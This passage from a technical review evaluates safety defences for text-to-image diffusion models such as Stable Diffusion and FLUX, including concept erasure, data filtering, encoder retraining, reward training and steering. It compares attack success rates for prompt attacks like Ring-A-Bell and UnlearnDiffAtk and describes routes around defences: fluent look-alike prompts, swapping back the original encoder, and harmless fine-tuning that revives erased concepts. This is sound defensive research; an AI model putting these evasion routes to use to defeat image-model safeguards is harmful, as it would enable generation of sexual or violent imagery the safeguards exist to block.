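| Version of FLUX.1 Dev | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell Union | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
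|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.53 | 75.74 | 81.70 | 71.91 | 87.23 |
| AC | 64.68 | 74.89 | 80.00 | 67.23 | 85.10 |
| ESD, strength 1 | 54.89 | 66.80 | 77.02 | 61.28 | 80.85 |
| ESD, strength 3 | 58.72 | 68.93 | 82.55 | 61.70 | 84.25 |
| EraseAnything | 53.19 | 51.48 | 61.28 | 57.44 | 78.72 |
| EAP | 61.28 | 65.53 | 79.57 | 70.63 | 86.38 |
| ConceptPrune | 48.51 | 50.21 | 52.76 | 41.70 | 55.74 |
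| MACE | 53.61 | 54.89 | 62.55 | 60.00 | 68.08 |

Erasure was much less effective against violence even before prompts were rewritten. Rewriting raised EraseAnything's rate by about 4 points, compared with 6 points for the unmodified model, and lowered ConceptPrune's. Violence is hard to erase because it has no single look or name, and Q16's poor accuracy makes all these rates less reliable.

An experiment could test whether rewritten prompts succeed because the request is clearer or because the wording has changed. Each erased model would receive three versions of the same request: the original prompt, a fluent description that avoids naming the concept, and an equally explicit prompt that names it. If only the description succeeded, the wording would be responsible. Jiang and colleagues didn't include the explicit prompt that names the concept, and it is unclear whether all eight models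 received the same rewritten prompts.

The team's claim that prompt attacks developed for Stable Diffusion transfer poorly to FLUX fits Ring-A-Bell's results on nudity reasonably well, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64 to 98 percent of the nudity prompts, depending on the erased version. UnlearnDiffAtk's main drawback is that it is slow. The team also notes that it often produces corrupted images, so some of the recorded successes may be poor pictures. Ring-A-Bell isn't weak on every concept, either. For a set of harmless objects that EraseAnything had erased, such as soccer balls and cars, Ring-A-Bell Union raised the recognition rate from 25.4 to 56.8 percent, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised it to 92.8 percent.

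Jiang and colleagues claim that all erasure on FLUX suppresses attention to the concept's tokens, but they base this on attention maps for AC, ESD, EAP and EraseAnything, not for MACE or ConceptPrune, the most robust of the group. ConceptPrune may do better because it removes neurons instead of suppressing a word. In *ActErase* (2026), four attacks on erased nudity succeeded at an average rate of 13.17 percent against ConceptPrune, 59.07 percent against ESD, 69.16 percent against UCE and 1.27 percent against STEREO. All four attacks work at the token level, so even STEREO's low rate is little evidence that it resists fluent rewriting.

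The ranking of erasure methods isn't settled either. When Gao and colleagues tested all 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet counted 605 instances of nudity from FLUX.1 Dev, 506 after ESD and 199 after EraseAnything. In a later test without an attack, Jiang and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found fewer failures with ESD than with EraseAnything. This is probably because each team has to choose which weights to use in place of the cross-attention layers FLUX lacks, so "ESD on FLUX" can refer to different procedures. UCE had the lowest count in the earlier test, at 173, but the later test omitted it because it badly distorted FLUX's images.

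Researchers working on newer models have begun to train on reworded prompts. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) uses 2,000 rewritten English prompts to erase sexual content and tests the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a newer flow model that many older methods can't be directly applied to. Training on rewritten prompts addresses ESD's narrow target, but the five test sets for sexual content are I2P and four collections of optimised prompts, so they don't show how well the method works against an attacker who writes fluent descriptions unlike those in training.

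Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, use an objective based only on the distribution of finished images, and they can mask neurons instead of fine-tuning the weights. This objective doesn't tie the concept to one word as directly as ESD's does, although the training prompts still limit which images it covers.

### Removed knowledge or a blocked route

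Researchers disagree about whether erasure removes information about a concept from the model or only stops the concept's name from producing images of it. Rewording the prompt should work much better in the second case, because another phrase may still produce those images.

An image without the concept doesn't prove that the concept is gone from the model's weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model also draws a coherent, unrelated image when the prompt is a random string of letters. They distinguish guidance-based avoidance, which leads the model away from a concept it still knows, from destruction-based removal, which makes the concept improbable. The study, which two of ESD's developers worked on, classifies ESD as guidance-based avoidance.

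The team erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then tried to recover them. One probe was textual inversion, which searches for a new text vector that reproduces the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, in percent. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

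| Method | Plain name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

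All seven methods appear to work when the prompt simply names the concept, but the other probes reveal differences. UCE and ESD-x mainly blocked the concept's name, while gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the concept's images, left little of the concept to recover. The model treated with STEREO resisted both prompt searches but completed a fifth of the half-finished pictures.

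Recovering a concept doesn't prove that the model still knew it. Researchers designed textual inversion to teach a model new subjects from a few pictures, so the search may have supplied part of what it found. A half-finished picture from the original model also contains some of the concept already. Running the same probes on a model that had never seen the concept would help rule this out. Failing to recover a concept doesn't prove that it is gone either, because a badly damaged model can't draw much of anything. The two methods with the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts, gradient ascent and STEREO, are among the hardest to recover from.

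Another of the team's probes largely avoids these problems because it gives the model no new information about the concept, so any images of the concept must come from information still in its weights. The probe keeps the plain prompt and adds random noise during denoising. With the usual sampler, which adds no noise, ESD-u almost never generated the erased concept. With the added noise, the classifier recognised the concept in 27.7 percent of cases. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, because the researchers chose the best image from several runs.

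Later fine-tuning provides similar evidence. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that erased concepts can return when users fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose, such as learning a new subject or style. Such training is unlikely to have taught the model those concepts. Li and colleagues also found that some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) hardly change during fine-tuning, and that their outputs drift back towards those of the original model. They therefore propose leaving these heads alone and making the erasure in parts of the network where later training is less likely to undo it. Jiang and colleagues restored erased concepts in FLUX with a small change to the weights.

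On balance, the evidence suggests that ESD, UCE and similar methods block the route to a concept without removing the concept itself. The evidence is less clear for destructive methods, partly because the damage that removes a concept also makes it hard to test whether the concept remains. Lu and colleagues didn't test fluent rewordings or concepts as abstract as violence, so their results don't show how easily a prompt in ordinary language could reach a concept by another route. Even removing a concept completely might not stop such a prompt from working, since the model could still assemble the picture from parts it had kept.

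### Leaving the concept out of the training data

Filtering the training data should give a clearer answer than erasure, since a concept the model never learned can't remain hidden in its weights. In an early large test, Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. Training took 150,000 GPU-hours, yet Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results don't show whether the filter missed some explicit pictures or the model assembled nudity from other material.

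Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering under controlled conditions in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material, because a model trained on both could combine them even if illegal images were removed. The team tested whether models trained without most pictures of children could still generate a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in chosen for legal and ethical reasons.

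The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors for pictures of children, and the best found 94 percent. In a dataset of billions of images, it would miss millions. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the resulting pictures. The filtered models had a high probability of producing a picture of a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts. If "high" means 95 percent, each prompt had at least a 22 percent chance of success. Children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also affected innocent requests, making it harder to get a picture of a playground.

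This result concerns a filter that missed some pictures, so it doesn't show that a model can invent a subject it never saw. A model needs to have learned the parts before it can recombine them. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) trained diffusion models on simple synthetic images and found that they could produce combinations absent from the training data. The ability appeared suddenly, because a combination requires several skills at once. If a picture needs three independent skills, a model that manages each one half the time succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, while a model that manages each one 90 percent of the time succeeds 73 percent of the time. A filter that removes combinations but leaves their parts may therefore become less effective as models improve.

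*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also finds reusable parts in diffusion models, in tests on coloured digits and photographs of faces. In those tests too, the model had already seen every element of the images, and only the combination was new.

Removing an ingredient from the training data altogether can work. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers filtered out all pictures of people and then couldn't get it to draw a person, but few users would want such a model. The ingredients of nudity and violence include skin, bodies, knives and the colour red, so a filter thorough enough to stop a model from recombining them would remove much of what people use these models for.

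Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could introduce a concept even after filtering had removed it completely. They conclude that current methods for filtering out pictures of children give limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open ones. They suggest that a defence for an open model should aim to make adding the missing concept take about as much work as training from scratch, which existing filters don't come close to doing.

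## Training the model to avoid harmful images

Safety training uses examples, often thousands of them, so it could cover more ways of wording a request than concept erasure, which usually starts from a concept's name. Developers can retrain the text encoder to produce almost the same vectors for an unsafe prompt as for a safe one, or they can train the denoising network to favor harmless images. Retrained encoders have some of the lowest attack success rates published for Stable Diffusion 1.4, around 1 percent, but hardly any of the attacks tested used fluent rewording.

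### Moving unsafe prompts towards safe ones

Let T₀ be the original text encoder and T the copy that developers retrain. Each training example pairs an unsafe prompt, u, with a safe one, s. In its simplest form, the loss is

L = [1 − cos(T(u), T₀(s))] + λ[1 − cos(T(s), T₀(s))]

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The term before the plus sign pulls the unsafe prompt towards the safe prompt's original position, and the term after it keeps the safe prompt in place. Training leaves the denoising network unchanged. Under the imaginary ban on bicycles, u might be "a boy on a bicycle" and s "a boy on a scooter". After training, both prompts should produce a scooter.

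Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the main methods differ in what they steer unsafe prompts towards. SafeCLIP steers each unsafe prompt towards a safe counterpart generated for it. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which shares some authors with the 2026 paper, instead uses a safe prompt that is already close to the unsafe one. AdvUnlearn steers unsafe prompts towards a neutral picture and relies on adversarial training, which means repeatedly searching for inputs that defeat the defence and retraining on them.

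DES, short for Distorting Embedding Space, sends unsafe prompts as far away as it can. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025), pair each unsafe prompt with the least similar safe prompt in the training set, so "a boy on a bicycle" might become a bowl of soup. They found that even these distant prompts were slightly similar to the word "nudity", so they subtract that word's vector, n, from the chosen safe vector, s*:

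t = s* − αn/‖n‖

The result, t, is the target for the unsafe prompt. Training then combines three losses, in which a tilde marks a vector from the encoder being retrained and e₀ is the original vector of an empty prompt:

L(unsafe) = 1 − cos(ũ, t)

L(safe) = [1 − cos(s̃, s)] + [1 − cos(s̃ + αn/‖n‖, s)]

L(nudity) = 1 − cos(ñ, e₀)

L = 0.3 L(safe) + 0.7 [L(unsafe) + L(nudity)]

The extra term in L(safe) restricts changes to clearly innocent prompts more than to ambiguous ones. L(nudity) makes the word "nudity" meaningless to the model, so the Ring-A-Bell attack has no useful direction to extract. Training on 6,911 prompt pairs takes 90 seconds and does not slow generation.

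This kind of training should cover misspellings, close synonyms and many optimised strings, because attacks such as MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell target the same vectors that the training changes.

Look-alikes should be much harder to cover. A text encoder represents "a nest holding three white table-tennis balls" as a harmless prompt, and the loss trains the encoder to keep its output for harmless prompts unchanged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *AEGIS* that text-encoder alignment may miss such prompts because their vectors contain nothing openly harmful. Retraining on a broader vocabulary could catch more of them, but it tends to distort how the encoder represents language in general. A description of the bicycle's parts is probably an intermediate case, because its vector might shift along with those of the unsafe prompts that resemble it.

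### Preferences and rewards

The other route trains the denoising network on pictures. AlignGuard uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other. Here each pair consists of a safe picture, x⁺, and an unsafe one, x⁻, for the same prompt p. The usual form of the loss for diffusion models compares the network with a frozen copy of itself:

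d(x) = ‖ε − ε(new)(xₜ, p)‖² − ‖ε − ε(frozen)(xₜ, p)‖²

L = −log σ(−β[d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)])

In these formulas, ε is the noise added to the picture, xₜ is the noisy result, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how far the network may move from the copy. A negative d(x) means the network denoises picture x better than the copy does. The loss therefore falls when the network improves more on the safe picture than on the unsafe one.

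A fixed set of pairs can't be adjusted to the images the model produces as training proceeds. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria et al., 2026) therefore generates and scores new images throughout training. Its scorer, HPSv2, is a version of CLIP trained on people's preferences between images. To get a safety direction, v, the method averages HPSv2's vectors for a few safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", subtracts the average for a few unsafe phrases, and scales the result to length 1.

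A prompt counts as unsafe if its vector, z(text), points away from v. For an unsafe prompt, the program shifts the vector before comparing it with the picture's vector, z(image):

z′ = (z(text) + 0.5v) / ‖z(text) + 0.5v‖

r = z(image) · z′

For a safe prompt, the reward r uses z(text) unchanged. The program makes 16 pictures from each prompt and compares each reward with the others in its group:

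Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes the denoising steps behind above-average pictures more likely and those behind below-average pictures less likely, with a cap on the size of each update. This procedure is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Because it compares only pictures from the same prompt, the reward effectively ranks them by

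z(image) · z(text) + 0.5 z(image) · v

This is the match with the prompt plus half the match with the safety direction. The image model still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce a safer picture from an unsafe prompt.

The reward depends on the picture, so it could in principle penalise a harmful image whatever words produced it. But the model learns only from the prompts used in training. Kumar and colleagues used about 1,900 nudity prompts, written with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. A look-alike prompt would probably also pass the test for safe text, and the reward would then be higher for pictures that match the prompt closely. The paper's algorithm shifts every prompt, which would reduce this problem, but the formula in the text shifts only unsafe ones.

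Kumar and colleagues examined synonyms, negations and prompts with few keywords, but they measured the prompts' vectors instead of generating images from them. The safety score rose with the strength of the shift in every case, which was inevitable because adding more of v to a vector always brings it closer to v.

They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on I2P:

| Version | Nude body parts found by NudeNet | Images flagged by Q16 |
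|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 646 | 48.9% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.07% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.43% |

The paper's abstract gives 15 body parts and 18.07 percent together, although no single version achieved both. The version with 18.07 percent learned mainly from nudity prompts, yet it also produced fewer flagged images of violence and self-harm. Kumar and colleagues list 19.82 percent for AlignGuard, which they call Safe-DPO. That figure can't be the average of the five category rates they give for it, because it is lower than all of them.

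Their experiments also show why a reward needs a positive goal. When the reward only penalised similarity to unsafe text, the model produced almost no nudity, but it also produced almost no recognisable pictures.

### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4

In July 2026 Yousaf and colleagues published the broadest comparison of encoder methods so far. They tested nine defences, including their own method, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five sets of prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

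| Method | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | I2P, sexual | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 42.7 | 34.3 | 98.1 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| SLD | 74.3 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 98.1 | 74.3 | 59.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 25.2 | 17.7 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 38.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 24.6 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 43.0 | 35.1 |
| RECE | 36.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 15.9 | 26.1 | 18.1 |
| MACE | 8.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
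| STEREO | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| SAGE | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DES | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

SLD steers the model during generation, and RECE, MACE and STEREO erase concepts from the weights. The other five methods retrain the text encoder, with very different results. SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP, which move an unsafe prompt to a related safe one, still fail on more than a third of the prompts on average. Moving the prompt only a short distance may leave enough of its original meaning for an optimised string to recover it.

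The differences among AdvUnlearn, DES and SAGE are too small to rank them. On the SneakyPrompt set of 124 prompts, 0.8 percent is one prompt, and on the Ring-A-Bell set of 107, 2.8 percent is three. Those three prompts account for more than half of DES's average.

Apart from the I2P prompts, all the sets come from automated attacks on words and tokens. None contains fluent rewrites by a language model. The attack prompts are fixed, so they are not adapted to the retrained encoder. All five sets concern nudity, and the only detector used is NudeNet, which can miss most violations on some systems.

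In a separate test, Yousaf and colleagues added training pairs on violence and illegal acts and used Q16 to judge images from six other I2P categories. The average rate of images flagged as harmful on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 30.1 percent to 5.1 percent with AdvUnlearn, 2.2 percent with DES and 1.4 percent with SAGE. Encoder training can reduce harms other than nudity, at least when nobody is attacking the model.

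### What the pictures lose

Most papers on safety training use two scores to measure how much it degrades ordinary pictures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. FID doesn't use the prompts, so a model can score well with attractive pictures of the wrong things. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well each picture matches its prompt, but CLIP is poor at counting and at telling which colour belongs to which object.

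TIFA turns a prompt into questions, which a vision-language model answers from the generated image. For "three blue teapots", the questions might cover whether there are teapots, how many there are and what colour they are. The score is the percentage of correct answers. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions.

| Method | TIFA | Relative fall in TIFA | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
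| None | 76.3 | – | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 1.2% | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| DES | 71.6 | 6.2% | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 17.3% | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 21.2% | 22.3 | 33.40 |

DES has a better FID than the original model and loses only one point of CLIPScore, but noticeably fewer questions about its images are answered correctly. Its score fell by 13 points on questions about food, from 84.1 to 71.1, but by only about one point on spatial relations. AdvUnlearn lost 19 points on counting. Scores fell more on long prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

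Yousaf and colleagues call the good FID and CLIPScore results an "illusion of high utility". That is fair for FID, but less so for CLIPScore, which ranks the original model and all nine defences in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. However, CLIPScore obscures the size of the loss and which subjects it affects. A fall from 26.5 to 23.9 looks minor to a reader who doesn't know how narrow the usual range is.

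SafeCLIP's poor result may depend on the version tested. Yousaf and colleagues used the set-up from their group's earlier SafeR-CLIP paper and measured an FID of 33.40 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ahn and Jung measured 17.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to their figure for the unmodified model.

### Embedding spread and SAGE

Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost detail to the arrangement of prompt vectors. They take B harmless prompts, scale each vector zᵢ to length 1, and measure the average squared distance from the mean vector z̄:

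S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

This is the embedding spread. Because every vector has length 1, the formula simplifies to

S = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

which equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts, counting each prompt's similarity to itself. If every prompt had the same vector, the spread would be 0. A smaller spread therefore means that the encoder represents different prompts more alike, which leaves the image network less information for telling two teapots from three.

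The ratio of the spread after training to the spread before it was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn. For food prompts under DES, it was 0.68. Under DES, the TIFA categories with lower ratios tended to have larger losses, with a correlation of −0.86.

Prompts can change places without changing the spread, so the team also checked whether each prompt kept its five nearest neighbours. For example, "three golden retrievers" should stay close to "three dogs" and far from "a cat". The overlap between old and new neighbours tracked the fall in TIFA slightly better than the spread did, with a correlation of −0.90.

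SAGE, short for Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization, adds two penalties to DES. One applies only when the spread falls below its original value, S₀:

L(spread) = max(0, S₀ − S)

The other protects neighbourhoods. For each harmless prompt, the program finds the 15 most similar prompts in the original encoder and computes the correlation, ρ, between the old and new similarities over all these pairs:

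L(neighbours) = 1 − ρ

Restoring the old arrangement could also restore unsafe associations, because even innocent prompts can be slightly similar to "nudity". The team therefore adds the original vector for "nudity" to the new vectors before computing their similarities. Without this step, the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts rose from 2.8 to 14.0 percent.

Adding the penalties separately gives better evidence of cause than the correlations do. The spread penalty alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbourhood penalty alone raised it to 76.0, almost the original 76.3. With both, the score was 75.4. Preserving the relations between prompts therefore seems to matter more than preserving the spread. However, using both penalties kept the average attack success rate lower, at 1.2 percent instead of 1.7.

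SAGE's safety result is less certain than its fidelity result. The team chose 15 neighbours after trying seven values on prompts from the same sets it used for the final comparison. Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 15.9 percent with 5 neighbours, 2.8 with 15, 11.2 with 25, 2.8 with 50 and 14.0 with 75. This irregular pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the setting, and the published version has one of the two lowest success rates.

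### Results on diffusion transformers

SAGE is considerably weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4, even though 2.1 is also a U-Net, with a different version of CLIP. The average success rate of attacks against SAGE rises from 1.2 to 12.2 percent, including 30.8 percent for Ring-A-Bell, and the TIFA score falls by 3.4 points, compared with 0.9 on version 1.4. Attacks against AlignGuard succeed more often, at 36.5 percent, and its TIFA score falls by almost the same amount as SAGE's. Yousaf and colleagues tested neither method on a diffusion transformer.

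Ahn and Jung applied DES to each of FLUX.1's text encoders separately, with the same settings, and report an attack success rate of 9.47 percent. They report that this is 76.5 percent lower than the rate for EraseAnything, which implies a rate of about 40 percent for EraseAnything. DES therefore seems to help on a transformer, but attacks succeed about 18 times as often as on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the rate was 0.52 percent.

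Some evidence suggests that encoder training could work on T5. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes how to recognise unsafe prompts from the end-of-text token's vector. The pattern it relies on appears in T5 as well as in two versions of CLIP, so T5 probably also holds a signal that training could change. But FLUX uses all of T5's token vectors, so changing only the end-of-text vector would not be enough.

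Reward training has reached flow models too. *FlowErase-RL* uses a version of GRPO designed for them, with a reward that *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) gives as

R = λ(erase) r(erase) + λ(quality) r(quality)

For nudity, r(erase) comes from a detector of sexual images, and r(quality) uses CLIP to discourage blank or distorted pictures. Training does not discourage the model from producing harmful images that the detector misses. The robustness tests used MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which are all token-level attacks.

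Wizwand's *Text-to-image generation on UATK*, an online listing of benchmark results, records a fall from 19.72 to 4.93 percent on FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, in December 2025. These rates are consistent with 28 and 7 successes on 142 prompts. The listing labels the defence only "Ours-Flux" and doesn't describe the attack or the judge, so the result is weak evidence of whether either kind of training works on FLUX.

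### Attackers who adapt

An attacker with the model's weights can search for prompts that defeat the retrained encoder. Yousaf and colleagues simulated this with U3-Attack, which searches for strings whose CLIP vectors match those of an unsafe phrase. They generated two images for each of 310 prompts. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker flagged 84.5 percent of the images from the original model, 6.8 percent from AdvUnlearn and 1.3 percent from SAGE. The Q16 classifier flagged 94.2, 2.6 and 2.3 percent, respectively.

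But this attack favours the defence, because SAGE has already moved the unsafe phrase's vector to a harmless place. A string that matches the new vector should therefore produce a harmless picture. An attacker who scored the pictures instead of matching vectors would avoid this problem. In their tests of DES, Ahn and Jung did include UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises towards an image, and they report better results than earlier defences.

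The clearest evidence about such attackers on transformers comes from work on erasure. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) introduces DICE, an erasure method for models that generate a picture in very few steps, and tests it on FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity, in percent.

| Attack and model | No defence | EraseAnything | ESD | UCE | DICE |
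|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, FLUX.1 schnell | 84.7 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 31.9 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 3.5 Turbo | 72.6 | 72.9 | 19.5 | 61.1 | 12.3 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, FLUX.1 schnell | 87.9 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 45.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, 3.5 Turbo | 94.1 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 88.2 | 26.5 |

Even the best defence failed on nearly half of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts on FLUX.1 schnell. Ring-A-Bell's 84.7 percent success rate on the undefended model is about twice the rate Jiang and colleagues measured on FLUX.1 Dev. The two tests may have used different prompts, but the higher rate weakens the claim that Ring-A-Bell transfers poorly to FLUX.

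These attacks still use odd tokens. Because the loss protects ordinary-looking text, a more relevant test for a retrained encoder would use an attacker who writes fluent prompts, looks at the images and tries again. Neither Yousaf and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues ran such a test. If the model is open, an attacker can skip the search and put the original encoder back.

### Harmless fine-tuning afterwards

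Erased concepts can return when someone fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose. Alam and colleagues designed SPQR (safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness) to measure how well different alignment methods withstand fine-tuning on harmless data. They align a model, fine-tune it on about 5,000 captioned pictures, and measure how often it produces harmful images before and after fine-tuning. The pictures come from COCO (a collection of everyday photographs), a version of COCO with captions in other languages, or sets of artistic and medical images.

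Alam and colleagues convert the change in harmfulness, Δh, into a robustness score:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

A higher score is better. The formula gives 0.5 when nothing changes, so a score above 0.5 should mean that the model became safer. The score is not the share of safety that remains.

| Model and method | Everyday photographs | Other languages | Art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
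| Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| SDXL, AdvUnlearn | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.318 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ESD | 0.559 | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, UCE | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.860 |
| FLUX, ESD | 0.682 | 0.315 | 0.650 |
| FLUX, UCE | 0.910 | 0.630 | 0.880 |

AdvUnlearn is among the least robust methods in the table, although it has the lowest attack success rate in the comparison by Yousaf and colleagues. It is the only encoder method tested here, so its weakness may not extend to DES or SAGE. Even before fine-tuning, it produced harmful images for about 11 percent of SPQR's prompts, which cover violence and crime as well as nudity.

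The main version of the test retrains the whole U-Net but not the text encoder, so AdvUnlearn's altered encoder was still in place when safety declined. The U-Net may have learned to produce the old pictures from the altered vectors. Small LoRA add-ons did less damage to most methods, but AdvUnlearn's score fell to 0.087. Developers could easily miss the decline because AdvUnlearn's FID and its match with prompts both improved after fine-tuning.

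The size of the decline is unclear because the published scores don't fit the formula. SalUn, an erasure method, initially produced harmful images for only 0.2 percent of prompts. If Δh is in percentage points, SalUn's scores can't exceed about 0.55, but its published scores go up to 1.000. If Δh is a fraction between −1 and 1, every score should lie between 0.27 and 0.73, but AdvUnlearn has a score of 0.159. The ranking may still be right, but we can't tell from the scores how many more harmful images a user would see.

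Repeating the alignment after fine-tuning restored 86 percent of the original safety level for RECE, 81 percent for ESD and 60 percent for FMN, another erasure method. A company that fine-tunes its own hosted model could make this a routine step. Someone who downloads an aligned model to teach it a new style would have to know that fine-tuning had weakened its safety and have the alignment code and data to restore it.

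## Steering the model while it generates

Steering acts during generation and doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add it to an existing model, adjust its strength and remove it. Some methods respond to the words of the prompt, while others respond to how the network uses those words or to the partly formed image. Rewording a request should work least well against methods that don't depend on the words.

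### Two methods from the U-Net period

Safe Latent Diffusion (2023) extends the guidance formula. Besides running the network with the user's prompt and with an empty one, the program runs it with a text that names unwanted content, and subtracts part of the resulting direction:

v = v(empty) + s · [v(prompt) − v(empty)] − s · μ · [v(unsafe) − v(empty)]

The weight μ is zero wherever the prompt isn't already pulling the picture towards the unwanted content. Under the imaginary ban on bicycles, the unsafe text would be "bicycle". The method requires an extra run of the network at each step.

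SAFREE (2025) also needs no training. It filters unsafe concepts out of the prompt's vectors, much like the projection that removes "bicycle" directions from an encoder's output.

Both methods were designed for U-Nets and have transferred to FLUX.1 Dev with different results. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of unsafe images from 38.8 to 21.2 percent on explicit prompts with added style words, and from 10.3 to 8.2 percent on 854 I2P prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion changes only the network's final prediction, which U-Nets and transformers both produce, and this probably helps it transfer.

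SAFREE did much worse. Xue and colleagues found that it raised the overall prompt-level ASR on FLUX.1 Dev from 53.97 to 61.34 percent, although it lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 77.79 to 67.00 percent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own adaptation of SAFREE for FLUX.1 Dev in *What Concepts Lie Within?*. Compared with no defence, the model still produced 90 percent as much detected nudity on explicit prompts, and 35.5 percent more on a set of MMA-Diffusion attacks.

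Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the architecture. Many safety methods edit a U-Net's cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. A correction to the input text vectors also may not last once the model mixes them with the image.

That doesn't explain why SAFREE helped on one transformer and hurt on another. The encoders may be part of the reason, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 still relies partly on CLIP's token vectors and FLUX does not.

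The adaptation may also be at fault. Xue and colleagues gave SAFREE keywords for six categories of harm but none for sexual content, yet on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the sexual category improved most, falling from 68.00 to 52.34 percent. This looks more like a general disturbance of the images than the removal of particular concepts.

### SafeDIG

Xue and colleagues' own method, SafeDIG, was published in May 2026. It starts from pairs of prompts. For each harmful prompt, the team writes a safe version that changes as little as possible, keeping the subject, style, lighting and composition. For a ban on bicycles, "a boy on a bicycle at dusk" might become "a boy on a scooter at dusk". The program runs both prompts and records the activations, a⁺ for the safe prompt and a⁻ for the harmful one, at a chosen point in the network. The difference

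a = a⁺ − a⁻

should point from harmful to safe, since the two prompts share nearly everything else.

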